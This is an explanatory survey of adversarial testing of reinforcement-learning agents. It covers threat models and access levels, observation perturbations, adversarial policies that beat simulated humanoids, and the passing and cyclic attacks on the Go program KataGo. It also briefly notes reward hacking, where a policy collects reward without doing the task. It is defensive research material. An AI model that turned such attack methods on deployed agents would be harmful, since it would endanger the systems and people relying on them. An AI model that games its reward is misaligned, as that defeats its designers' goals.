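# Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning agents and control policies

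## What is a control policy, and what does it mean to attack one?

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as turning on the heat when the room falls below a set temperature. The policies that steer legged robots, play Go at a superhuman level or drive simulated cars are neural networks, which engineers mostly train by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to increase its rewards.

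Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is the deliberate search for situations in which such a policy fails. Ordinary evaluation is a poor way to find these situations because it measures average performance. A robot that falls once in 10,000 runs has almost the same average score as one that never falls, and a few hundred test runs will probably not include a fall. A tester who chooses the pushes and sensor errors, instead of waiting for them to occur, is much more likely to see one.

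### Fifty decisions a second

In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy that got the MIT Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot 30 centimetres tall and weighing 9 kilograms, to run at 3.9 metres per second. Fifty times a second, the onboard computer collects the angles and speeds of the robot's twelve joints and the direction of gravity relative to its body, which gives the tilt. It adds the twelve outputs of the previous step and three numbers from the operator's remote control (forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn), for a total of 42 numbers. The network takes in this set and the 15 before it, and outputs twelve target joint positions. A simple feedback rule then converts those targets into motor torques. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a more recent learned policy that also ran at 50 hertz,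 on another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, while it played an attack-and-defence game against a person.

Researchers describe this loop as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state s is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including things no sensor measures, such as how slippery the floor is. The action a is the list of twelve joint targets. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, a fiftieth of a second later. For a robot, physics determines these probabilities. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward r is one number per step. Margolis and colleagues rewarded their robot for matching the commanded speeds and subtracted penalties for rolling and pitching, for heavy torques and jerky changes of action, and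 for legs that hit each other. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count.

In this notation a policy is a function π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish yields a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on. The return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

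Training adjusts the network weights to maximize the expected return. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward two seconds ahead (100 steps) counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1%.

The robot never has the full state, only its sensor readings. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations x and a function O(x | s) for the probability of each observation in each state. The policy chooses its action based on x. The Mini Cheetah's network takes in a history because no sensor measures friction or load, but the network can estimate both from how the joints have responded over the past 0.3 seconds. The policy's information about the world can also be wrong, and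 a tester can make it wrong on purpose.

Almost all of the learning happens in a simulator, a program that computes the transitions. Margolis and colleagues ran 4,000 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 400 million steps, about 92 days of robot time, in under three hours on one graphics card. To prepare the policy for the real world, they varied the simulated physics at random, which is called domain randomisation. Ground friction ranged from 0.05 to 4, the payload from minus 1 to plus 3 kilograms, and motor strength from 90% to 110%. The finished policy was therefore trained on many disturbances, but all of them were generated at random.

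Training an agent to play a game also requires an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy or earlier version of the agent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated wrestlers and penalty-takers that had practised against old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. KataGo, the Go program attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), also learned by self-play. One would expect self-play to leave few easy weaknesses, because the agent tends to run into the obvious exploits and learn to stop them.

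### Where a tester can intervene

Attacking a policy means deliberately changing something in this loop to make the policy fail, without changing the policy itself. The policy under test is called the victim. The adversary is the process that makes these changes, and is often a second learned policy. Engineers call any input the tester controls a disturbance, and it can enter the loop at several points.

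The earliest thing a tester can change is the starting conditions. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source testing tool, gives the example of an agent that lands a spaceship. A tester might start it unusually high with little fuel. The tester might also change the physics, by doubling gravity or adding wind, or change the observations, so that the altimeter reads too high and the agent fires its thrusters too late. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a walking robot and also varies the operator's commands. The policy has to follow whatever speed and turning rate the remote control or navigation software sends, and a badly timed sequence of legal commands can be hazardous. The tests also push the simulated robot's body and feet with forces that its sensors do not report. An attacker can also tamper with actions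 between the network and the motors, and *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions malicious hardware in an actuator as a way to do it.

An attacker can also be another agent in the victim's environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker usually cannot edit a victim's inputs. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by walking in front of the car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. An attack that works only through the adversary's own behaviour is harder to mount, but more believable when it succeeds.

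*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards among attackers' targets, along with the environment, observations, actions and policies. Tampering with the reward corrupts an agent while it learns. A finished policy does not take the reward as an input, so deleting the reward function would not change its behaviour. A tester can still ask whether the reward measured what the designers wanted, since the policy may have learned to collect reward without doing the task.

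Some of these interventions take more work than others. Schott and colleagues note that a tester can perturb observations or actions in any simulator by overwriting a list of numbers as it passes between functions, but must modify the simulator itself to perturb the state or the physics. This may partly explain why the early literature consists largely of attacks on observations.

A threat model states which of these things the adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows about the victim. Without one, a successful attack is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues make this point about a rival attack on KataGo, in which the attackers added two carefully chosen moves to the board and the program then played badly. They observe that an attacker who can force moves on an opponent has simpler ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

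### What the tester may know

A tester with black-box access sees only the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries had this kind of access. They could play the same victim any number of times but never saw its weights. With grey-box access, the tester can also put any input to the victim's network and read the output, still without seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues assumed this level of access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of a Go program at home. With white-box access, the tester can also see the network's weights, its internal activations, and often a value estimate, which is the network's forecast of its return.

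Papers use the term "black-box" differently. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts an attacker without the weights as black-box even if they know the network's architecture, and other papers extend the term to attackers who have the simulator the victim trained in. A claim that an attack works "black-box" therefore needs to be checked for what the attacker could access.

The level of access affects how quickly an attacker can search for a successful attack. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries in a simulated football game. Those that could read the victim's activations played as well after 5 million steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million. They conclude that methods requiring white-box access help defenders more, because developers normally have that access to their own systems and outside attackers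 normally do not.

In nearly all of this work the victim is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the attack. Gleave and colleagues defend this as the realistic case. Where safety matters, it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce faults that nobody has tested for. But a frozen victim cannot adapt to an attacker as a learning opponent could.

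Freezing also simplifies the mathematics. Two players who both learn form a game, in which each one's best move depends on what the other is becoming. Once the victim's policy π_v is fixed, it is just another part of the environment. The next state depends on the adversary's action and on the victim's, but the victim's action is now a draw from a fixed distribution, so one can fold it into the transition function:

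T_adv(s, a_adv) = T(s, a_adv, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with the adversary as its only agent. The tester can train it with the same algorithms used to train the victim, rewarding the adversary when the victim fails.

### The first attacks

The field began by borrowing from image classification, where researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture's pixels, invisible to a person, could make a classifier give a wrong answer. In February 2017 Huang, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that this also works on agents that play Atari games from the screen. For every pixel they computed the direction of change that would most weaken the policy's preferred action, then shifted all pixels by the same small amount in those directions. They tested four games and three training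 algorithms. In many cases a shift of one thousandth of the brightness range, too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the agent's score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game often worked too, though less strongly. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration the same year. Working independently on the game Pong, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that the timing of an attack matters. Perturbing some 120 frames per game, only when the agent's value estimate was high because it was about to score, did much more damage than perturbing 125 frames spread evenly. An attacker can't use timing this way against an image classifier, which handles each picture separately. The problem persists. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, ran 192 combinations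 of attack and defence and found that some common defences hurt the agent more than the attacks did.

### Why it differs from testing a chatbot

Somebody who red-teams a chatbot writes a prompt, reads the reply and decides whether it is acceptable. Automated red-teaming often follows the same pattern. When Casper and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a small language model, each trial lasted a single step, in which the model produced some text and the text was scored for toxicity. Conversations can run longer, but every turn produces text that a person can read.

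It is hard to judge a controller by reading its inputs and outputs. The more capable of the two walking policies that Shi and colleagues attacked takes in 341 numbers every 0.02 seconds, of which 208 are samples of the height of the ground. The standard simulated humanoid has 348 inputs and 17 outputs per step, according to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025). Twenty seconds of walking on 341 inputs produces 341,000 numbers, too many for anyone to read. Reading them wouldn't help much anyway, because a single action is rarely wrong in itself. A knee target a few degrees off may be a mistake or a good recovery from a stumble, depending on what the other eleven joints are doing and what happened half a second earlier.

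The harm may also come long after its cause. In the games KataGo lost to Wang and colleagues' adversary, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost a large group of stones. It had made the mistake many moves earlier. If a robot takes 50 actions a second and falls four seconds after an error, it has taken 200 actions in between.

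These differences leave the tester with three problems. One is defining failure. No reader judges the output, so somebody has to write down in advance a condition that a computer can check. Shi and colleagues count a fall or a collision of the robot's body as failure. That is easy to agree on, but for many tasks nobody can say exactly what correct behaviour would be, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Low reward is an unreliable substitute, because a robot that walks at the wrong speed scores badly without being in any danger.

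The tester then has to find a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that this is mostly done in simulation because the systems are often too complex for a mathematical proof of safety, and real-world trials can be too dangerous during development. Even in simulation, the search space is enormous, because the tester is looking for a sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. If the tester can only push left, push right or do nothing at each time step, one second of walking (50 time steps) allows 3⁵⁰ sequences, about 7 × 10²³. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a summary of the methods, distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating the probability requires many failures, while the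 other two goals require only one.

The remaining problem is keeping the disturbances realistic. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton force, which will flatten a 50-kilogram robot without the tester learning anything. They cap the size of every disturbance and how fast it may change, basing the caps on experience with robots in the field. The Stanford summary proposes a probability model over whole sequences of disturbances, built from expert knowledge or recorded data. The whole sequence has to be judged because a thousand small pushes can each be ordinary but come in an order and with timing that no wind or uneven floor would produce. A failure caused by such a sequence may be too improbable to bother with if the only threat is bad luck, but not if somebody might be pushing on purpose.

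## Can an opponent beat a strong agent by behaving strangely?

A policy that shares its environment with other agents reacts to what they do, so an attacker who controls one of those agents can look for behaviour that triggers a bad reaction. Gleave and colleagues call an agent trained to do this an adversarial policy. It can only make moves that any other player could make.

Because the victim is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary one-player learning problem. The attacker trains a new network, starting from random weights, by having it play the victim repeatedly. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their network only at the end of each game, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a draw, and gave it no hints about how to play. A black-box attacker has to learn by trial and error even if it knows the game's physics exactly, because it has no formula for the victim's reactions.

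### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games in a physics simulator: a penalty shoot-out, a sumo bout between humanoids, a sumo bout between four-legged "ants", and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each agent observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

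The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of its games against the runner, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and lay there with its limbs contorted, never standing up, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversarial goalkeeper in the shoot-out never stood up either.

A sumo wrestler loses at once if it falls, so that adversary instead knelt in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, which was less than ordinary opponents managed. Some of these wins may depend on a rule change. The game's creators scored a bout as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, while Gleave and colleagues scored it as a loss for the wrestler that fell.

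To find out why lying down worked, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by replacing the opponent's joint positions in its observations with fixed numbers for a typical starting pose. The blindfold hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, the blindfolded runner won 99% of its games. The runner had therefore been falling because of the numbers describing the adversary's limbs, not because the adversary was physically in its way. An ideally rational agent never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner had learned to use its opponent's joint positions while playing upright opponents, and it kept using them when they were no longer useful.

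Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would have the same effect, using one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. In the shoot-out they won between 30% and 50%, perhaps because a kicker sometimes misses anyway. Most of the victims could therefore cope with strange opponents that had not been trained to beat them.

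The victims' internal activations support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations per time step while a victim played a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used it to measure how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, and those against a random opponent were only slightly more probable. The random opponent almost never won at You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations cannot fully explain the adversary's success. The adversary had found the particular unusual poses that lead the victim to act badly. Unusual activations are also a doubtful sign of an attack, because in humanoid sumo, ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's.

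The adversaries did much worse in sumo with ant bodies than with humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer inputs, since an ant's joint positions come to 15 numbers and a humanoid's to 24. Several studies of image classifiers had already linked larger inputs to greater vulnerability. But an ant also stands on four legs and is probably harder to topple, so this comparison is weak evidence that the number of inputs matters.

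### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent much stronger than the simulated runner would have similar weaknesses. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays Go, an inherently adversarial game, far better than any human, and many thousands of people had used it since 2019 without, as far as the researchers know, exploiting the weaknesses they found.

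Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's network takes in a position and has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before it moves, the program also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, by walking down from the current position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. At each of its own turns on the way down, it follows the move c with the highest score:

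score(c) = V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value estimate of the positions already explored through move c, P(c) is the probability that the network gives the move, n(c) is the number of positions explored through it, N is the number explored through all moves from that point, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has hardly explored. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. The search budget is a number of visits, roughly the number of positions added to the tree for each move KataGo plays. When the budget runs out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

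Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network that had a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that it plays like one of Europe's top 100 players without search, and better than any human with about 128 or more search visits.

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself, and it learns only from its own turns because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary also searches, so it needs a model of its opponent's moves. In self-play, a program can use its own network as that model. In adversarial tree search, the adversary draws a move from KataGo's network whenever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, which is why it needs grey-box access. The model is imperfect because the real KataGo searches before it moves. A more exact version simulates that search as well, but this multiplies the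 computation by KataGo's search budget, so the researchers used it only for comparison.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to a superhuman opponent, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary with a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak version and move on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the longer of two training runs, the adversary played the newest network first without search, then with 2 visits, 4, 8, and finally 131,072. The adversary's small network needs about one-fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

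### Winning by passing

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few stones around the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

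Under the rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary's corner counted, but KataGo's much larger area did not because it still contained some of the adversary's stray stones. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last stone, its network predicted, on average, a win by 134.5 points, when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

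Many Go players would say that KataGo really won these games. At the end of such a game, two people would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, leaving KataGo far ahead. On this view, the adversary won on a technicality, and we learn nothing about KataGo's play from the result.

Wang and colleagues answer the charge of unfairness by pointing out that KataGo lost under the rules they had set it to use, which were at least as common in its training as any other variant. Its network receives the rules as an input, and they had switched off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way. This is a good answer, because KataGo had the information it needed and would have won by playing on. But the failure is shallow, and it reveals little about whether KataGo can misjudge a fight on the board. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while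 it still has useful moves, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. A little search also stopped the adversary, which could no longer win once KataGo used 32 visits.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo. This adversary wins by capturing a huge group of stones that KataGo could easily have saved. KataGo would also lose these games under human scoring, so the objection about technicalities does not apply.

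A Go expert on the team analyzed one game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board that a normal player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded the square with stones that joined into a ring, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a wide margin with a move that someone with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

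The adversary keeps winning when KataGo searches far more than it needs to for superhuman play. Wang and colleagues report these results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough, since with 50 games a 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 84%. Still, ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, which is too slow for a routine defence. The attack also wins or loses by a wide margin. In the games at ten million visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

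More search helps KataGo. The team's expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, each taken from the last point at which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary that trains against more search learns to set longer traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of games with low search, and 8.4 moves before it in games that the fully trained adversary won against ten million visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

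This adversary took much more computing power to train than the first one. Training used 14% as much as KataGo's had, although a version that had used 7.6% was already winning 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Much of the computing power went to running KataGo's own search during the games. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo had played.

Nobody has fully explained the mistake. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to the start, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this idea by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other, while the state of the game was nearly the same. KataGo's evaluations of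 the two differed dramatically, and the difference showed up strongly in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. This ties the mistake to the ring shape but does not confirm the double counting. Rings are rare in normal games, so few appeared in KataGo's training.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

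People were better at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer assistance. The project's page *Human games* lists wins over KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and 14 wins in 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead big enough for a top human player to beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt and Sai.

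A match in July 2026 shows how large a nine-stone head start is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). In the second game, Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, defended it with careful conventional play for almost five hours, and won by four and a half points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). The best player in the world needed a head start to win a close game, while Pelrine could give a similar program nine stones and still win.

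The attack has become common knowledge among professionals. In August 2026 the former champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He also said he could have beaten AlphaGo, which won their 2017 match 3–0, if he had known the trick in time. Nobody has tested that claim on AlphaGo itself, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which a trained adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, at 800 visits.

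KataGo's developers have trained it on ring positions since December 2022. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that a new cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

### Why self-play leaves such weaknesses

The adversaries that beat KataGo are bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public server and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It modelled its human opponents in these games as KataGo. A more accurate model might have helped it a little, but the researchers doubt that it would have won many more games.

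The results form a circle, in which KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A game is transitive if its players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked beat the lower-ranked. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, is not transitive. Go looks transitive, and rating systems treat it that way, as do Wang and colleagues when they estimate KataGo's strength from chains of matches between programs. Earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, which would mean that strange opponents pose little threat to an expert program.

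The circle also helps to tell an exploit from plain superiority. An attacker could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program, but it would beat the novice as well. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call this an attack, because it would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo. Gleave and colleagues had found a similar circle among their humanoids. The adversarial blocker beat the normal runner, which did slightly better than the ordinary blocker. The ordinary blocker beat the blindfolded runner, which in turn beat the adversarial blocker.

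Game theorists have a measure for this kind of weakness, called exploitability. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against a fixed policy than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly:

exploitability(π_v) = max over π of u(π, π_v) − v*

Here u(π, π_v) is the expected score of an opponent π against the policy π_v, and v* is the value of the game for that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock is as exploitable as possible, since an opponent who always plays paper wins every time. Exploitability is zero for a player who picks among the three options at random with equal probability.

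Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that a tester trains gives a lower bound, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0.5 by symmetry. An adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. An adversary's failure to win would not show that exploitability is low, because the adversary may have been badly trained.

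Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is the best possible reply to the other. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can then exploit either one. Certain idealized forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium, which is the main theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce robust agents. Gleave and colleagues showed that self-play in practice can fall well short of equilibrium. Their blocker could have raised its win rate from 47% to 86% by lying down, so it was not playing the best reply to the runner, and the two had not reached an equilibrium after more than 680 million training steps.

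Self-play can leave a strong agent with weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In a non-transitive game, training can cycle through the same strategies, as when a player learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Training can also settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a very different strategy would. Gleave and colleagues suggest that their attack works in such cases because the adversary starts from random weights, far from the strategies that the victim's training partners had settled on. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) add in *SUB-PLAY* that no finite amount of self-play guarantees an equilibrium, and that finding one in games with many agents is computationally hard even in theory.

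Shared errors probably matter too, because self-play removes the weaknesses that come up in games between copies of the agent, and two players with the same error seldom expose it. A copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way as KataGo does, so its evaluation gives it no reason to aim for one, and if one arises by chance, it may not find the capture.

More training did not steadily reduce the problem either. The cyclic adversary that beat the newest network did much worse against a very early, far weaker version of KataGo. The team's expert thinks the early version did not recognize the trap, but played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones. The newer version makes fewer unnecessary moves, which left it open to the attack.

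### Later attacks

Researchers have since changed what the adversary can see, who it is and what it can do. Casper and colleagues gave adversaries the victim's action probabilities, its value estimate, its final-layer activations, or all three. In simulated football, these white-box adversaries learned about ten times faster than black-box ones. The value estimate is useful because one side's expected gain is roughly the other's expected loss, so the adversary gets a forecast of its own return without learning one. The adversaries that could see the activations did best.

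Ma and colleagues instead limited what the attacker could see. In their main game, a team of slow predators, the victim, chases faster prey that the attacker controls, and each prey may see only some of the predators. They trained a separate policy for each number of visible predators and let the policies share experience, because some of these situations are rare. The victims' performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the view. But this baseline is weak, because the "normal" prey moved at a fixed speed and in a fixed direction until it hit something. The attack worked even when the prey could not see the predators at all, and the trained prey mostly ran to the edge of the map at full speed. Some of the effect may therefore come from sensible fleeing that would work against any predator, rather than from exploiting a weakness in these ones. However,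 the method beat prey trained by self-play in nearly every test, so practising against the actual victim gave some advantage.

An adversary need not be the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task. A bystander doesn't know the victim's reward, so the researchers rewarded it for signs of failure that it could observe, such as damage to the victim or delay. In a one-on-one fight in the strategy game StarCraft II, the victim's win rate fell from 100% to 4% when a neutral unit was present. With three hostile cars at a simulated road junction, a self-driving car's success rate fell from 72% to 28%. The bystanders may confuse the victim or just get in its way. Either would be a problem for a road user, but we can't tell which is happening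 from win rates alone. Gleave and colleagues answered that question for the humanoids by blindfolding the victim, and the same test would be useful here.

In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the adversary can do something no ordinary player can: remove some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses, as a broken actuator or a withdrawn software permission would. In a simplified poker game with 5,531 distinguishable situations for the victim, the victim lost 0.09 units per hand with all its actions available, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained adversary chose which to remove. The adversary does the most damage by removing the best action in situations that come up often and where the remaining action is much worse. In a small grid game where the victim tries to reach a goal, always removing the "up" action did no harm because the victim found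 another route, but choosing which action to remove based on the victim's position cut its average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

Kujur's victims kept training while actions were missing, but they did not recover. This doesn't reveal a blind spot like KataGo's, because even a perfect player can do worse with fewer options. The result is more useful for finding out which abilities an agent depends on most.

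A tester can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations in which a multi-agent policy does badly. It is faster than training an adversary and works with any type of agent, but the tester still has to check whether a real opponent could bring about the situations it finds.

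## How much harm can small errors in an agent's observations do?

An observation perturbation gives the victim a slightly wrong reading of the world without changing the world itself, unlike an adversarial policy, which makes real changes that the victim observes correctly. If GPS places a car two metres to the left of its true position, the car may plan a sensible route from the wrong place and drive into a wall. The error might come from a faulty sensor or from an attacker who has broken into the link between the sensor and the network. Studying the worst error of a given size covers both cases, because no sensor fault of that size can lower the expected return more.

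### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) for each state s, containing the observations that the adversary may show the victim when the true state is s. For a robot, B(s) might contain every reading in which no sensor is off by more than a fixed amount.

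At each step, the adversary picks a false observation ŝ from B(s). The victim acts on ŝ, so its action comes from π(a | ŝ). The next state still depends on the true state s, so it comes from P(s′ | s, a). The adversary has no memory and always shows the same false observation for a given state.

Now freeze the victim and let Ṽ(s) be its expected return from state s under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies this equation:

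Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The bracket contains the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this over the victim's possible actions and the possible next states. The minimum means that the adversary chooses the false observation that makes this average lowest. Because Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, the adversary takes all future steps into account, and will forgo a small loss to the victim now to cause a larger one later.

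If there are few enough states to list, a computer can solve the equation iteratively. It starts with every value at zero, tries every allowed false observation in every state, keeps the lowest result, and repeats until the values stop changing. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 the error at least halves every 69 rounds. The method works because the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as it would against a frozen opponent in a game. Its actions are false observations, and its reward is the victim's loss.

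### A perfect policy that earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The victim can stay where it is or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and for each step it stays in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, which at γ = 0.99 gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

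Now let the adversary show any state in place of any other. When the victim is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, and the victim stays and earns nothing. When it is in state 2 or 3, the adversary shows it state 1, and it moves on and again earns nothing. A victim that ignores its observations and tosses a coin does much better, because the adversary has no hold on it. These are the returns under the worst adversary for each policy:

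| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

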